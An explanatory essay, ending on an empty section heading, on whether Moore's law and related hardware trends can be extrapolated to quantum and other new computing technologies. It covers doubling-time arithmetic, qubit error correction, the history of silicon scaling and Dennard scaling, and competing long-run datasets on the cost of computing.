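# Whether Moore's law and similar hardware trends can be extrapolated to new computing technologies

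## What it means to extrapolate a hardware trend

A hardware trend is a regular change over time in one measured property of computing hardware, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the number of operations a dollar buys. Extrapolating it means assuming that the change will continue at its past rate and using that rate to predict future values. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which Gordon Moore first put at one year and later at two. People disagree about whether extrapolation also works for newer technologies, such as quantum computers or chips that compute with light, partly because there is so little past data on them.

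Silicon has a long record of growth in transistor counts. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* lists a 1971 microprocessor with 2,308 transistors and a 2021 one with 58.2 billion, and the counts in between fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That line follows the industry's leading edge, because the chart in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) keeps only the chip with the most transistors when the data list several for one year.

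Counts of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, have a short and uneven record. *Is there a “Moore's law” for quantum computing?* (Ezratty, 2023) collects the counts of the main makers. D-Wave, which builds special-purpose machines for optimisation, went from 4 qubits in 2007 to 128 in 2012 and 5,000 in 2020, which is close to exponential growth, and then nearly stalled. Google announced 72 qubits in 2018, used 53 for its best-known experiment in 2019 and was back at 72 in 2022. IBM revealed a 433-qubit chip in November 2022, but the Nighthawk r2 chip it introduced in September 2026 has 120, according to *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* (Dotson, 2026). IBM now also quotes the number of operations the chip supports, more than 7,500. Before fitting a trend to these counts, a forecaster has to decide whether they measure the same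 thing.

People who forecast AI care whether hardware trends will carry over to new technologies because growth in computing power has contributed to growth in what AI systems can do. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) also makes this connection. If improvement in silicon chips slows, the later supply of computing power will depend on whether another technology takes over.

The stakes are more immediate for code-breaking. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could decrypt much of what common encryption protects today. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026), the director of the US budget office, wrote that no such machine is yet known, but told federal agencies to remove as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030 and to finish the remaining systems by 2035. Replacing encryption takes years, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant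 encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A machine that is ten years away can therefore matter now. The urgency does not come only from quantum hardware. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the agency's December 2026 advisory came days after Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, without breaking them in practice.

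### The arithmetic of doubling times

Suppose a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years. After t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

On an ordinary graph this curve hugs the floor for a long time and then shoots up, which makes it hard to judge by eye. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

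log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T,

which is a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed.

The doubling time between two points on the line is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings. The 2021 chip had about 25 million times as many transistors as the 1971 chip. That is 24.6 doublings in 50 years, or one every 2.03 years.

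Reversing the calculation gives the time an improvement will take. A 100-fold improvement requires 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years if each doubling takes two years and 20 years if each takes three.

| Growth wanted | Doublings needed | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
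| 100,000-fold | 16.6 | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The gap between a two-year and a three-year doubling time is realistic. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that transistor counts were doubling about every three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law*.

An error in the doubling time matters more when the forecaster is predicting how good the hardware will be at a given date. Two forecasts that start at the same level, one doubling every two years and the other every three, differ by a factor of two after six years and by a factor of 32 after 30 years. If transistor counts had doubled every three years from 1971, the 2021 chip would have had about 240 million transistors instead of 58.2 billion.

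The historical growth rate of qubit counts is itself uncertain. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) found that the number of qubits at a constant error rate had historically taken more than two years to double, but that qubit counts in superconducting machines might have begun doubling every year after 2016. It estimated that a useful error-corrected machine would need at least 100,000 times as many qubits as the devices of the day, with error rates 10 to 100 times lower. A 100,000-fold increase in qubits alone would take about 17 years at the faster rate and more than 33 at the slower one, and both rates are readings of the same small dataset. The report warned that any time frame obtained by extrapolation would be very uncertain.

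### Three claims that go by one name

An appeal to Moore's law can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that a technology will keep improving at its own past rate. Evidence for or against it comes from a long record in one unit, an account of what drove the improvement and whether those causes still operate, and hindcasting, which means fitting the method to data up to a past date and scoring its predictions of what followed. The National Academies committee thought extrapolation had worked for silicon chips and gene sequencing because both had a stable measure that was a good proxy for progress. The choice of measure matters even within one technology. Transistor counts kept climbing past 2020, while clock speeds, as Ezratty points out, had nearly stalled for 15 years by 2023. Extrapolating both trends in the early 2000s would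 have predicted transistor counts correctly but greatly overestimated clock speeds.

It is much harder to show that a new technology will improve at its predecessor's rate, so that quantum or optical machines would keep doubling every two years after silicon stops. Fifty years of transistor data cannot settle this, because they cover only transistors. The relevant evidence is what happened when one computing technology replaced another, and whether the causes of the old trend still apply. Ezratty doubts that they do for quantum computing. Moore's law was driven by better lithography, which prints ever finer patterns on silicon, and by a mass market, first for home computers and then for smartphones. Qubits are not getting much denser, and he expects their economics to resemble those of the small, specialised supercomputer market.

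The inheritance claim is easier to defend for the whole industry than for a single technology. Buyers want computation and don't much care what produces it, so the price of an operation might keep falling through a change of technology even if no single technology improves for long. Showing such a trend requires a price series that spans several technologies. That series will be biased, because it omits candidates that never displaced the incumbent.

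One can also claim only that a new technology will improve exponentially at its own rate, without any link to silicon. The evidence has to come from the technology itself, with enough comparable measurements to tell an exponential from some other rising curve, and from the history of other technologies at the same age. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) acknowledge that this evidence is thin. They describe exponential progress in qubits as a generally optimistic assumption and support it by pointing to the many other technologies whose costs have fallen exponentially.

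An extrapolation is also better supported when a known mechanism drives the trend. In semiconductors, sales paid for research that improved chips, and better chips sold more widely. The National Academies committee called this a virtuous cycle and judged in 2019 that it had not yet begun for quantum computing, where investment was still largely speculative. The committee thought that without an early commercial use, funding was less likely to grow fast enough to support a curve like Moore's. Quantum computing also has no single device to follow. Makers build qubits from trapped ions, neutral atoms, superconducting circuits, photons and other systems, and a better laser for holding atoms does not improve a superconducting chip.

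A short record doesn't refute the claim. Moore extrapolated from five data points, by Ezratty's count. But many other people have presumably done the same, and we remember Moore's projection because it held.

A new computing technology could improve exponentially without inheriting silicon's trend. If qubit counts doubled every five years for decades, for example, quantum hardware would have an exponential trend of its own. Showing that a quantum chip is nothing like a silicon chip is therefore evidence that quantum hardware won't inherit silicon's trend, but it leaves open whether quantum hardware will improve exponentially.

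### Qubits, errors and error correction

A qubit is a physical system with two states in which a machine can store quantum information. Sevilla and Riedel's examples are a particle that points up or down and a current that runs clockwise or counterclockwise in a superconducting wire. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ weights, but measuring them yields only n ordinary bits, not the weights. The bits are random, with probabilities that depend on the weights, so a quantum algorithm has to make the contributions of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement.

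Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that heat, stray electromagnetic fields and contact with the surroundings disrupt superpositions, a process called decoherence. Engineers cannot completely isolate qubits to prevent this, because they also need to control them. Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* presents every type of qubit as an attempt to reconcile isolation with control.

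The usual measure of quantum hardware quality is the gate error rate, the probability that one operation, usually on two qubits, goes wrong. If that probability is p, a run of m operations finishes without error with probability (1 − p)^m. At one error per thousand operations, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without error 37 percent of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Statistical processing of the noisy results makes somewhat longer runs usable. Still, the physicist John Preskill sees no persuasive theoretical argument that commercially viable uses will be found without error correction (*Beyond NISQ*, 2025).

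Quantum error correction distinguishes physical qubits, the actual devices, from logical qubits. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum information encoded across several physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors. Because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, the machine stores the state in the relations among many qubits rather than in spare copies. It repeatedly checks whether groups of qubits still have the expected relations and uses any discrepancies to locate errors, without measuring the stored information. Quanta Magazine's *How Quantum Computers Will Correct Their Errors* (2021) describes a scheme that spreads a single qubit's state over nine. For large computations, *Mind the gaps* (2025) estimates roughly 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, counting helper qubits and the overhead of operating on encoded data.

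Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so adding them to the code lowers the logical error rate only when the physical error rate is below a value called the error threshold. Above the threshold, errors arrive faster than the machine can remove them, and a bigger code raises the logical error rate. Below it, according to *Blueprinting quantum computing systems* (2023), the logical error rate falls exponentially as the square grid of physical qubits gets wider. The grid's width sets the code distance, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can cause an undetected logical error. Sevilla and Riedel put the threshold at about 1 percent for the surface code, the leading scheme for superconducting qubits.

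A quantum computer must correct errors using the same faulty gates that cause them, and one bad gate between two qubits can turn one error into two. A fault-tolerant computer arranges its operations so that it can correct errors during a computation without letting them spread. The threshold theorem, which appears in *Special Session* (2023), guarantees that such a computer can run an arbitrarily long computation if its physical error rates stay below a critical value. The additional qubits and time it needs grow slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

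The error threshold complicates trend forecasts. With the surface code and a gate error rate of 2 percent, a machine supports no logical qubits whether it has 10,000 physical qubits or 20,000. The number of physical qubits can therefore double on schedule for years without producing any logical qubits. The National Academies committee expected that, below the threshold, logical qubits would double faster than physical ones as long as quality kept improving, because each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits when the devices are better. Ezratty found in 2023 that qubit counts had so far grown faster than quality. In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, a team at the California Institute of Technology trapped a record 6,100 atoms as qubits, with long coherence times, but ran no computation on them.

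### Which problems get faster

A quantum computer with working logical qubits would still not be a faster version of an ordinary processor. Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve some problems exponentially faster than a classical machine, and his method for factoring large numbers threatens present-day encryption. For most mathematical problems, however, Sevilla and Riedel expect no quantum speed-up. They think quantum processors are likely to be specialised units that work alongside a conventional computer, as graphics chips do. For the same reason, the Simons Foundation's *A Quantum Continuation for Moore's Law?* (2020) flatly rejects the idea that quantum computers are the answer to the end of Moore's law.

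Ezratty notes that many of the quantum algorithms that help bring only a modest gain. The standard quantum method for searching an unsorted list, for instance, needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of the list's length, so a million entries take on the order of a thousand steps. Slow gates and error correction can cancel out this saving.

In 2019 Hartmut Neven of Google suggested that quantum computing power grows doubly exponentially, because the number of qubits rises exponentially with time and the number of weights needed to describe them rises exponentially with the number of qubits. Ezratty objects that a larger description does not automatically mean more speed, even with perfect qubits, because only a few algorithms can exploit it. Ordinary operations per second are useful for both payrolls and weather models, whereas the usefulness of a quantum computer depends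 on the problem. A machine that could factor a large number in a day might offer no advantage on another task.

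## How Moore's law was produced in silicon

Moore's law began as an extrapolation from a young technology. In 1965 the integrated circuit, which combines transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, was only a few years old. Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that many customers still wanted to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. *Electronics* magazine had asked Moore, who ran research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. He wanted to show that the technology had a future and did not expect his prediction to be very precise.

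### Five data points and a cost curve

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the cost per component. A piece of silicon costs about the same to process however many components it carries, so adding components makes each one cheaper. Adding components also makes a fatal defect more likely, and beyond some number the loss of working chips outweighs the saving. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965.

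A small model reproduces the curve. Let a chip cost C to make and carry n components, each with the same small chance, 1/m, of a fatal defect. About e^(−n/m) of the chips will work, so a component on a working chip costs

C × e^(n/m) / n,

which is lowest when n = m. If engineers halve the defect rate, m doubles, so the cheapest chip has twice as many components and each of them costs half as much. A steady percentage improvement in manufacturing therefore gives exponential growth in the cheapest size.

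To see how fast that size was growing, Moore plotted five Fairchild devices. EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices* identifies them as a single transistor from 1959 and circuits with 7, 18, 34 and 58 components from about 1962 to 1965. Going from 1 component to 58 is 5.9 doublings in six years. According to Mollick (2006), Fairchild had not yet released the last of the five. Moore extended the line by ten years, more than the six his data covered, and predicted 65,000 components in 1975.

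Moore also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was feasible. With the tolerances of 1965, a square inch of silicon had room for a quarter of a million components, so 65,000 would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. He argued that raising the yield, the share of chips that work, would take engineering but no new basic research, and that a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every source of heat. Anyone who cites Moore's five data points as a precedent for extrapolating from a short record of progress in quantum computing needs a comparable feasibility check. In mid-2018 the National Academies committee found no fundamental obstacle to a large error-corrected quantum computer, but it knew of no public design for one.

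Moore's forecast was about one doubling too high. The most complex chip on his 1975 chart, a 16-kilobit memory, had about 32,000 components by his later count. The chart had no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Mollick notes that the circuits of those years would have fallen below the line.

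### The 1975 revision

By 1975, Moore had co-founded Intel and had enough data to examine the sources of the growth. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the increase since 1959 into three factors.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Device and circuit "cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
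| All three | about 64,000 | 16 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean better use of the chip's surface, for instance by shrinking the unused gaps that isolate components from one another. Cleverness had contributed the most to the growth in the number of components, but it was about to run out. In the newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), the active areas already lay side by side, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without this contribution, he expected the number of components to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

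Splitting the trend into its causes gave Moore nearly the right growth rate, but inside knowledge misled him about when growth would slow. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore found in 1995 that continuing this rate from 1975 would have matched the next two decades better than his forecast of a doubling every two years. He had also forecast the slowdown five years later than he otherwise would have, because he knew that Intel was preparing much larger CCD memories. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from the packaging could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive, the new memories never became commercial products, and growth slowed at once.

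### Finer lines and Dennard scaling

Line width improved the most steadily of the three factors. Chip makers print circuits by photolithography, projecting light through a patterned mask onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating and then etching the pattern. Halving the width of both the lines and the gaps between them fits four times as many components into the same area. Lines shrank from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and in 1995 the resulting gain in density still followed the same exponential trend.

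Experts repeatedly misjudged the next obstacle to reducing line width, and extrapolation did better. According to Mollick, the industry expected photolithography to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive replacements that proved unnecessary. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to get past 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that some in the industry had said the same about one micrometre. Ten years later chip makers had reached 0.09 micrometres, still using light.

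Packing transistors more densely would have been of limited use if the chip had overheated. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to avoid this by shrinking a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together. Suppose a designer divides both by k. Then k² times as many transistors fit into each unit of area, and each switches k times as fast. The energy of a switching event is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance, the charge the device stores per volt. Since C and V both fall by a factor of k, the energy falls by k³. Power per unit of area is the product of density, switching rate and energy per switch:

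k² × k × 1/k³ = 1.

When the dimensions and voltage of transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4, twice as many fit in the same area, and each switches 40 percent faster and uses nearly two-thirds less energy per switch. The chip therefore produces no more heat per unit of area. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without this scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted.

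The industry followed Dennard's rule only some of the time. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s while their features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Manufacturers could do this because they had moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly when it switches and needed about a tenth of the power. Voltage then fell roughly in step with feature size until the 0.13-micrometre generation. Power density still rose about 30-fold, largely because designers doubled clock speeds with every generation, faster than the transistors themselves were improving.

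### What stopped in the mid-2000s

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Some current leaks through even below the threshold, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower it. The thermal voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature, determines how fast the leakage grows, and as Dennard noted in 1974, it does not shrink with the transistor. Even in an ideal device, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten.

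Once the threshold voltage could fall no further, lowering the supply voltage saved energy only by making circuits slower. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onwards, and that the slowdown had started a generation earlier in high-performance processors. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues reported that leakage had come to account for a significant share of the power used by fast chips at 90 nanometres.

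| Property | Dimensions and voltage divided by k | Dimensions divided by k, voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × k² | × k² |
| Clock speed | × k | unchanged |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ k³ | ÷ k |
| Power per area | unchanged | × k |

Clock speeds stopped rising in 2007, according to The Shape of Code. Transistor counts continued to grow, because leakage does not prevent manufacturers from printing finer lines, and designers increasingly used the extra transistors to do work in parallel. As Horowitz and colleagues explain, two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, provided the program can be split into parts. Graphics processors, whose price-performance is now used in AI forecasts, take this approach much further.

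By 2026, "Moore's law" covered several trends that had once moved together but no longer did. Transistor counts were still rising, though more slowly than before by Gelsinger's 2023 estimate. Switching energy was still falling, but more slowly than under Dennard's rule. The cost of a transistor, which was Moore's original subject, depends on how many fit on a chip and how much the factory costs.

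### Cheaper chips and dearer factories

Finer lines required more expensive factories, which customers had to pay for. Some of the first large buyers were in the public sector. EEJournal reports that by 1965 the Apollo guidance computer programme had bought about 200,000 of Fairchild's logic chips at $20 to $30 each. Moore wrote that year that integration was almost mandatory for new military systems. By then, most commercial computer makers were designing or starting to produce machines with integrated circuits. These machines cost less and performed better than those without integrated circuits.

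From then on, the loop depended on elastic demand: when the price halves, buyers take more than twice as much, so total spending rises. Moore estimated in 1995 that the price of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960. Over roughly the same period, American chip manufacturing grew from 0.04 percent of GDP in 1958 to 0.77 percent in 1997, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), so the number of transistors sold must have risen far more than ten-million-fold. All this output also gave manufacturers practice, the source of the savings behind Wright's law, which relates unit cost to cumulative production.

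Equipment costs grew exponentially as well. A production machine cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first factory in 1968, and in 1995 Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed no more wafers per hour, although each wafer (the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips) had 16 times the area. New plants were starting to cost more than $2 billion. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped set up Intel, is the rule that the cost of equipping a chip plant doubles every four years.

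Moore feared that capital costs would slow the industry at least as much as physical limits. These costs were rising far faster than revenue, and revenue could not grow fast enough to match them for long. He calculated that, at its past growth rate, the industry would grow from 0.1 percent of world output in 1986 to about 10 percent in 2025 and 100 percent by the middle of the century.

Rock's law has not held at its original rate either. If costs had doubled every four years, a plant that cost $2 billion in 1995 would have cost $64 billion by 2015. *The price of independence*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, puts a modern plant at well over $12 billion and a single lithography machine at around $200 million. The comparison is rough because plants differ in capacity, but costs seem to have grown much more slowly than the rule predicts. That may be part of why the industry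 could keep paying for new factories.

### Roadmaps and the self-fulfilling target

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, coatings, masks and design software at about the same time, and different companies supply them. In the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began drawing up a national roadmap, which gave dates for successive line widths and listed the technical problems that suppliers would have to solve. The version that Moore used in 1995 ran to 2010. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its last edition appeared in 2016.

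Moore thought the industry kept to his law at least partly because it had adopted the law as a target. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies know they have to stay on the curve to remain competitive. He adds that once Japanese firms understood the fourfold steps in memory capacity, they knew where the industry was heading and became formidable competitors. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports that he later said the law had almost come to drive the industry. Intel copied each new production process exactly from plant to plant to reach full volume sooner, and Moore told Fortune (2002) that this let the company set a faster pace for its competitors.

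The timing counts against the strongest version of the claim that manufacturers produced Moore's law by aiming for it. Growth was fastest between 1959 and 1975, when the number of components on a chip doubled every year and hardly anyone was trying to match the trend. Mollick quotes Moore as saying of the 1975 revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." In Mollick's account, the pace became fixed only around 1980, when manufacturers had settled on a few production methods, memory chips and microprocessors had become the leading products, and foreign competition had intensified. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

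Mollick also thinks that some of the law's accuracy came from rewriting it. The doubling time was one year in 1965 and two in 1975, and popular accounts later made it 18 months. The quantity being measured changed too, from components at minimum cost to memory density and then to processor speed. Because people can restate the law after each change in the industry, it is hard to disprove.

Having a target also did not sustain the trends that ran into physical limits. After 2005, chip makers had good reason to want lower voltages and faster clocks but could not get them at acceptable power. The target probably made progress steadier, since suppliers knew when their parts had to be ready. A roadmap for qubits could give the makers of lasers, refrigerators and control electronics the same guidance, if the qubits themselves can improve on schedule.

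### The growing research effort

Holding the doubling time constant took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of transistor counts as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Growth held at about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014 while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, so productivity by this definition fell by the same factor.

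Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Productivity fell 18-fold if an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Both definitions produce the same exponential curve, so the data cannot show which is right. Bloom and colleagues call their own definition convenient and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

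The objection weakens the claim about ideas more than it weakens the warning for forecasters. However ideas are defined, a doubling in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as one in the early 1970s. The straight line on the logarithmic chart therefore depended on a research workforce that doubled about every ten years. Anyone who extends the line is also assuming that someone will keep paying for that growth.

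### Whether quantum computing has a revenue loop

In 2019 the National Academies committee saw no such loop in quantum computing. It thought that a profitable use for noisy machines with a few hundred qubits could start one, because sales would pay for better machines and attract skilled people. If the first useful machine needed far more qubits, governments and other funders willing to wait could still keep the field going. In the worst case, funding would run out, researchers would leave, and the field's bad reputation would hold it back for a long time. The committee expected the critical period to begin in the early 2020s, when existing programmes would need renewal.

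The profitable use did not arrive on that schedule. Ezratty wrote in March 2023 that quantum computers had not yet reached real utility, and in 2025 Preskill doubted that they would have commercial uses without error correction. But the worst case did not follow either. IBM, for example, was still introducing new processors in September 2026. Investors, governments and companies with other income can evidently support hardware development for years before customers do.

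The early history of chips partly supports this reply, because the Apollo programme paid $20 to $30 for a circuit with seven components. But the programme was buying working parts for a computer that had to be small and light, and Fairchild could sell similar parts to other customers. Quantum research funding, by contrast, pays for the next machine without showing whether anyone will buy it.

If quantum hardware needed research effort to rise as fast as silicon's did, funders would also have to increase their support by about 7 percent a year for decades. Without sales, each increase would depend on persuading them again. Even after the main scientific problems are solved, the first sales may be years away. Directors of other large engineering projects told the committee that a complex system takes at least 8 to 10 years to fund, develop, build and demonstrate once its design is final.

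## Earlier changes of computing technology, from relays to Josephson junctions

Other technologies made computing cheaper before silicon did. The US census of 1890 used electromechanical tabulators, and later machines used relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before engineers put whole circuits on a chip. If computing improved steadily through all these changes, a forecaster could expect it to keep improving after silicon, even without knowing which technology will replace it.

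### Kurzweil's five paradigms

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for this view in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He sorted them into five "paradigms": electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

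In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and levels off as the method nears its limits. Another paradigm then takes over, so the S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious successor. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates.

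He also proposed a cause that does not depend on silicon, namely that better computers help engineers design better computers. Let W be the stock of knowledge about building computers and N the amount spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power in use. Then

dW/dt = k × N × W,

where k is a constant. With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, and the doubling time gets shorter and shorter.

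Kurzweil assumed these proportions without measuring them, and silicon fits them poorly. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in research effort. In Kurzweil's model, that rise should have made transistor counts grow faster, but their growth rate held steady.

### Whether the slope held

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a larger dataset for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), with the performance and prices of 253 devices, starting with pencil and paper. He set the speed of hand calculation at one unit, roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For later machines he linked a series of tests, from addition times to modern benchmarks. He then estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing power fell in each period.

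| Period | Main technology | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 to 1945 | Hand calculation, mechanical and electromechanical machines | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945 to 1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | Tubes, then transistors | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | Transistors | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | Microprocessors | 22% | 3.2 years |
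| 1985 to 1995 | Microprocessors | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995 to 2006 | Microprocessors | 61% | 1.1 years |

The rate of improvement rose with the change from mechanical to electronic machines. Nordhaus's estimated rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and his best estimate for when the rate changed is 1944. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time would mean a 10,000-fold improvement between 1910 and 1950, whereas Nordhaus's rates imply about a 12-fold improvement, nearly all of it after 1945.

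The early data are poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but trusted the price and performance figures for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. An error of that size is still too small to explain the difference between his estimates and Kurzweil's. Mechanical calculators also did not perform much better than older methods. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four events out of five.

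The record after 1945 supports Kurzweil much better. Costs fell by more than a third a year while transistors replaced tubes, and they were still falling quickly when microprocessors arrived. But the rate varied more within the microprocessor era than it had between tubes and transistors. Nordhaus found only two clear accelerations, in 1945 and 1985, and the second happened without any change of technology. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. His rates imply that costs halved about 41 times between 1945 and 2006. About 23 of those halvings came after 1975 from improvements to microprocessors, so more than half of the post-war trend is evidence about a single technology.

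Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took cloud computing and new types of chip into account and found that the cost of computing has continued to fall rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. Kurzweil's formula implies that the decline should have sped up, with the doubling time shortening from about 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 years in 2023.

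The strongest evidence that a trend carried over from one technology to another comes from energy efficiency. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) combined Nordhaus's performance data with measurements of the power each computer drew at full load. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The doubling time was 1.35 years for tube machines up to 1958 and 1.52 years for personal computers from 1975. Efficiency jumped during the switch to transistors, then improved more slowly for a while.

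These rates are similar because designers made both tubes and transistors faster by making them smaller and reducing the charge they had to move, which also saved energy. Koomey (2010) reported that a steady exponential accounts for about 98 percent of the variation for all computers since 1946 (R² = 0.983).

Such a close fit can hide a change in the growth rate. Efficiency rose about a trillion-fold over the period, so a few slower years at the end barely affect the fit. Koomey reanalysed the 2011 data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years since 2000. He attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Data that the chip maker AMD gave him for 2008 to 2016 followed the slower trend. In 2011 he and his colleagues had written that they fully expected the historical improvement to continue, although the slowdown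 was already in their data.

Later measurements also show efficiency improving more slowly than the old trend. Prieto, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the best efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Their sample covered 9,682 machines, according to the University of Granada's *energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 27 months*. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. That is about a 15-fold gain in ten years, compared with about 80-fold under the old trend.

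### Winners and missing candidates

Kurzweil chose famous machines, and machines usually become famous because they succeeded or were ahead of their time. Leaving out failures does little harm when tracking what buyers paid for computing, since few people bought the failures. But it makes his chart a poor guide to whether a particular new technology will take over, because the chart does not show what share of candidate technologies succeed.

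That share was small even inside one company. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) lists at least seven kinds of memory that IBM was pursuing in the 1950s, including magnetic drums, mercury delay lines and several types of vacuum tube. Magnetic cores became the standard. A forecaster who applied the growth rate of computer memory as a whole to one of the seven would probably have been wrong about that device, even if the overall rate was right.

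A chart with many machines also provides less evidence about changes of technology than it seems to, because each change is only one observation, however many machines came before and after it. Integrated circuits and microprocessors still consist of transistors, so the fast trend has survived only one replacement of the basic switch since 1945, from tubes to transistors. Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, wrote in 2008 that no solid-state rival to the transistor had appeared in four decades.

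### Whether a successor will be ready

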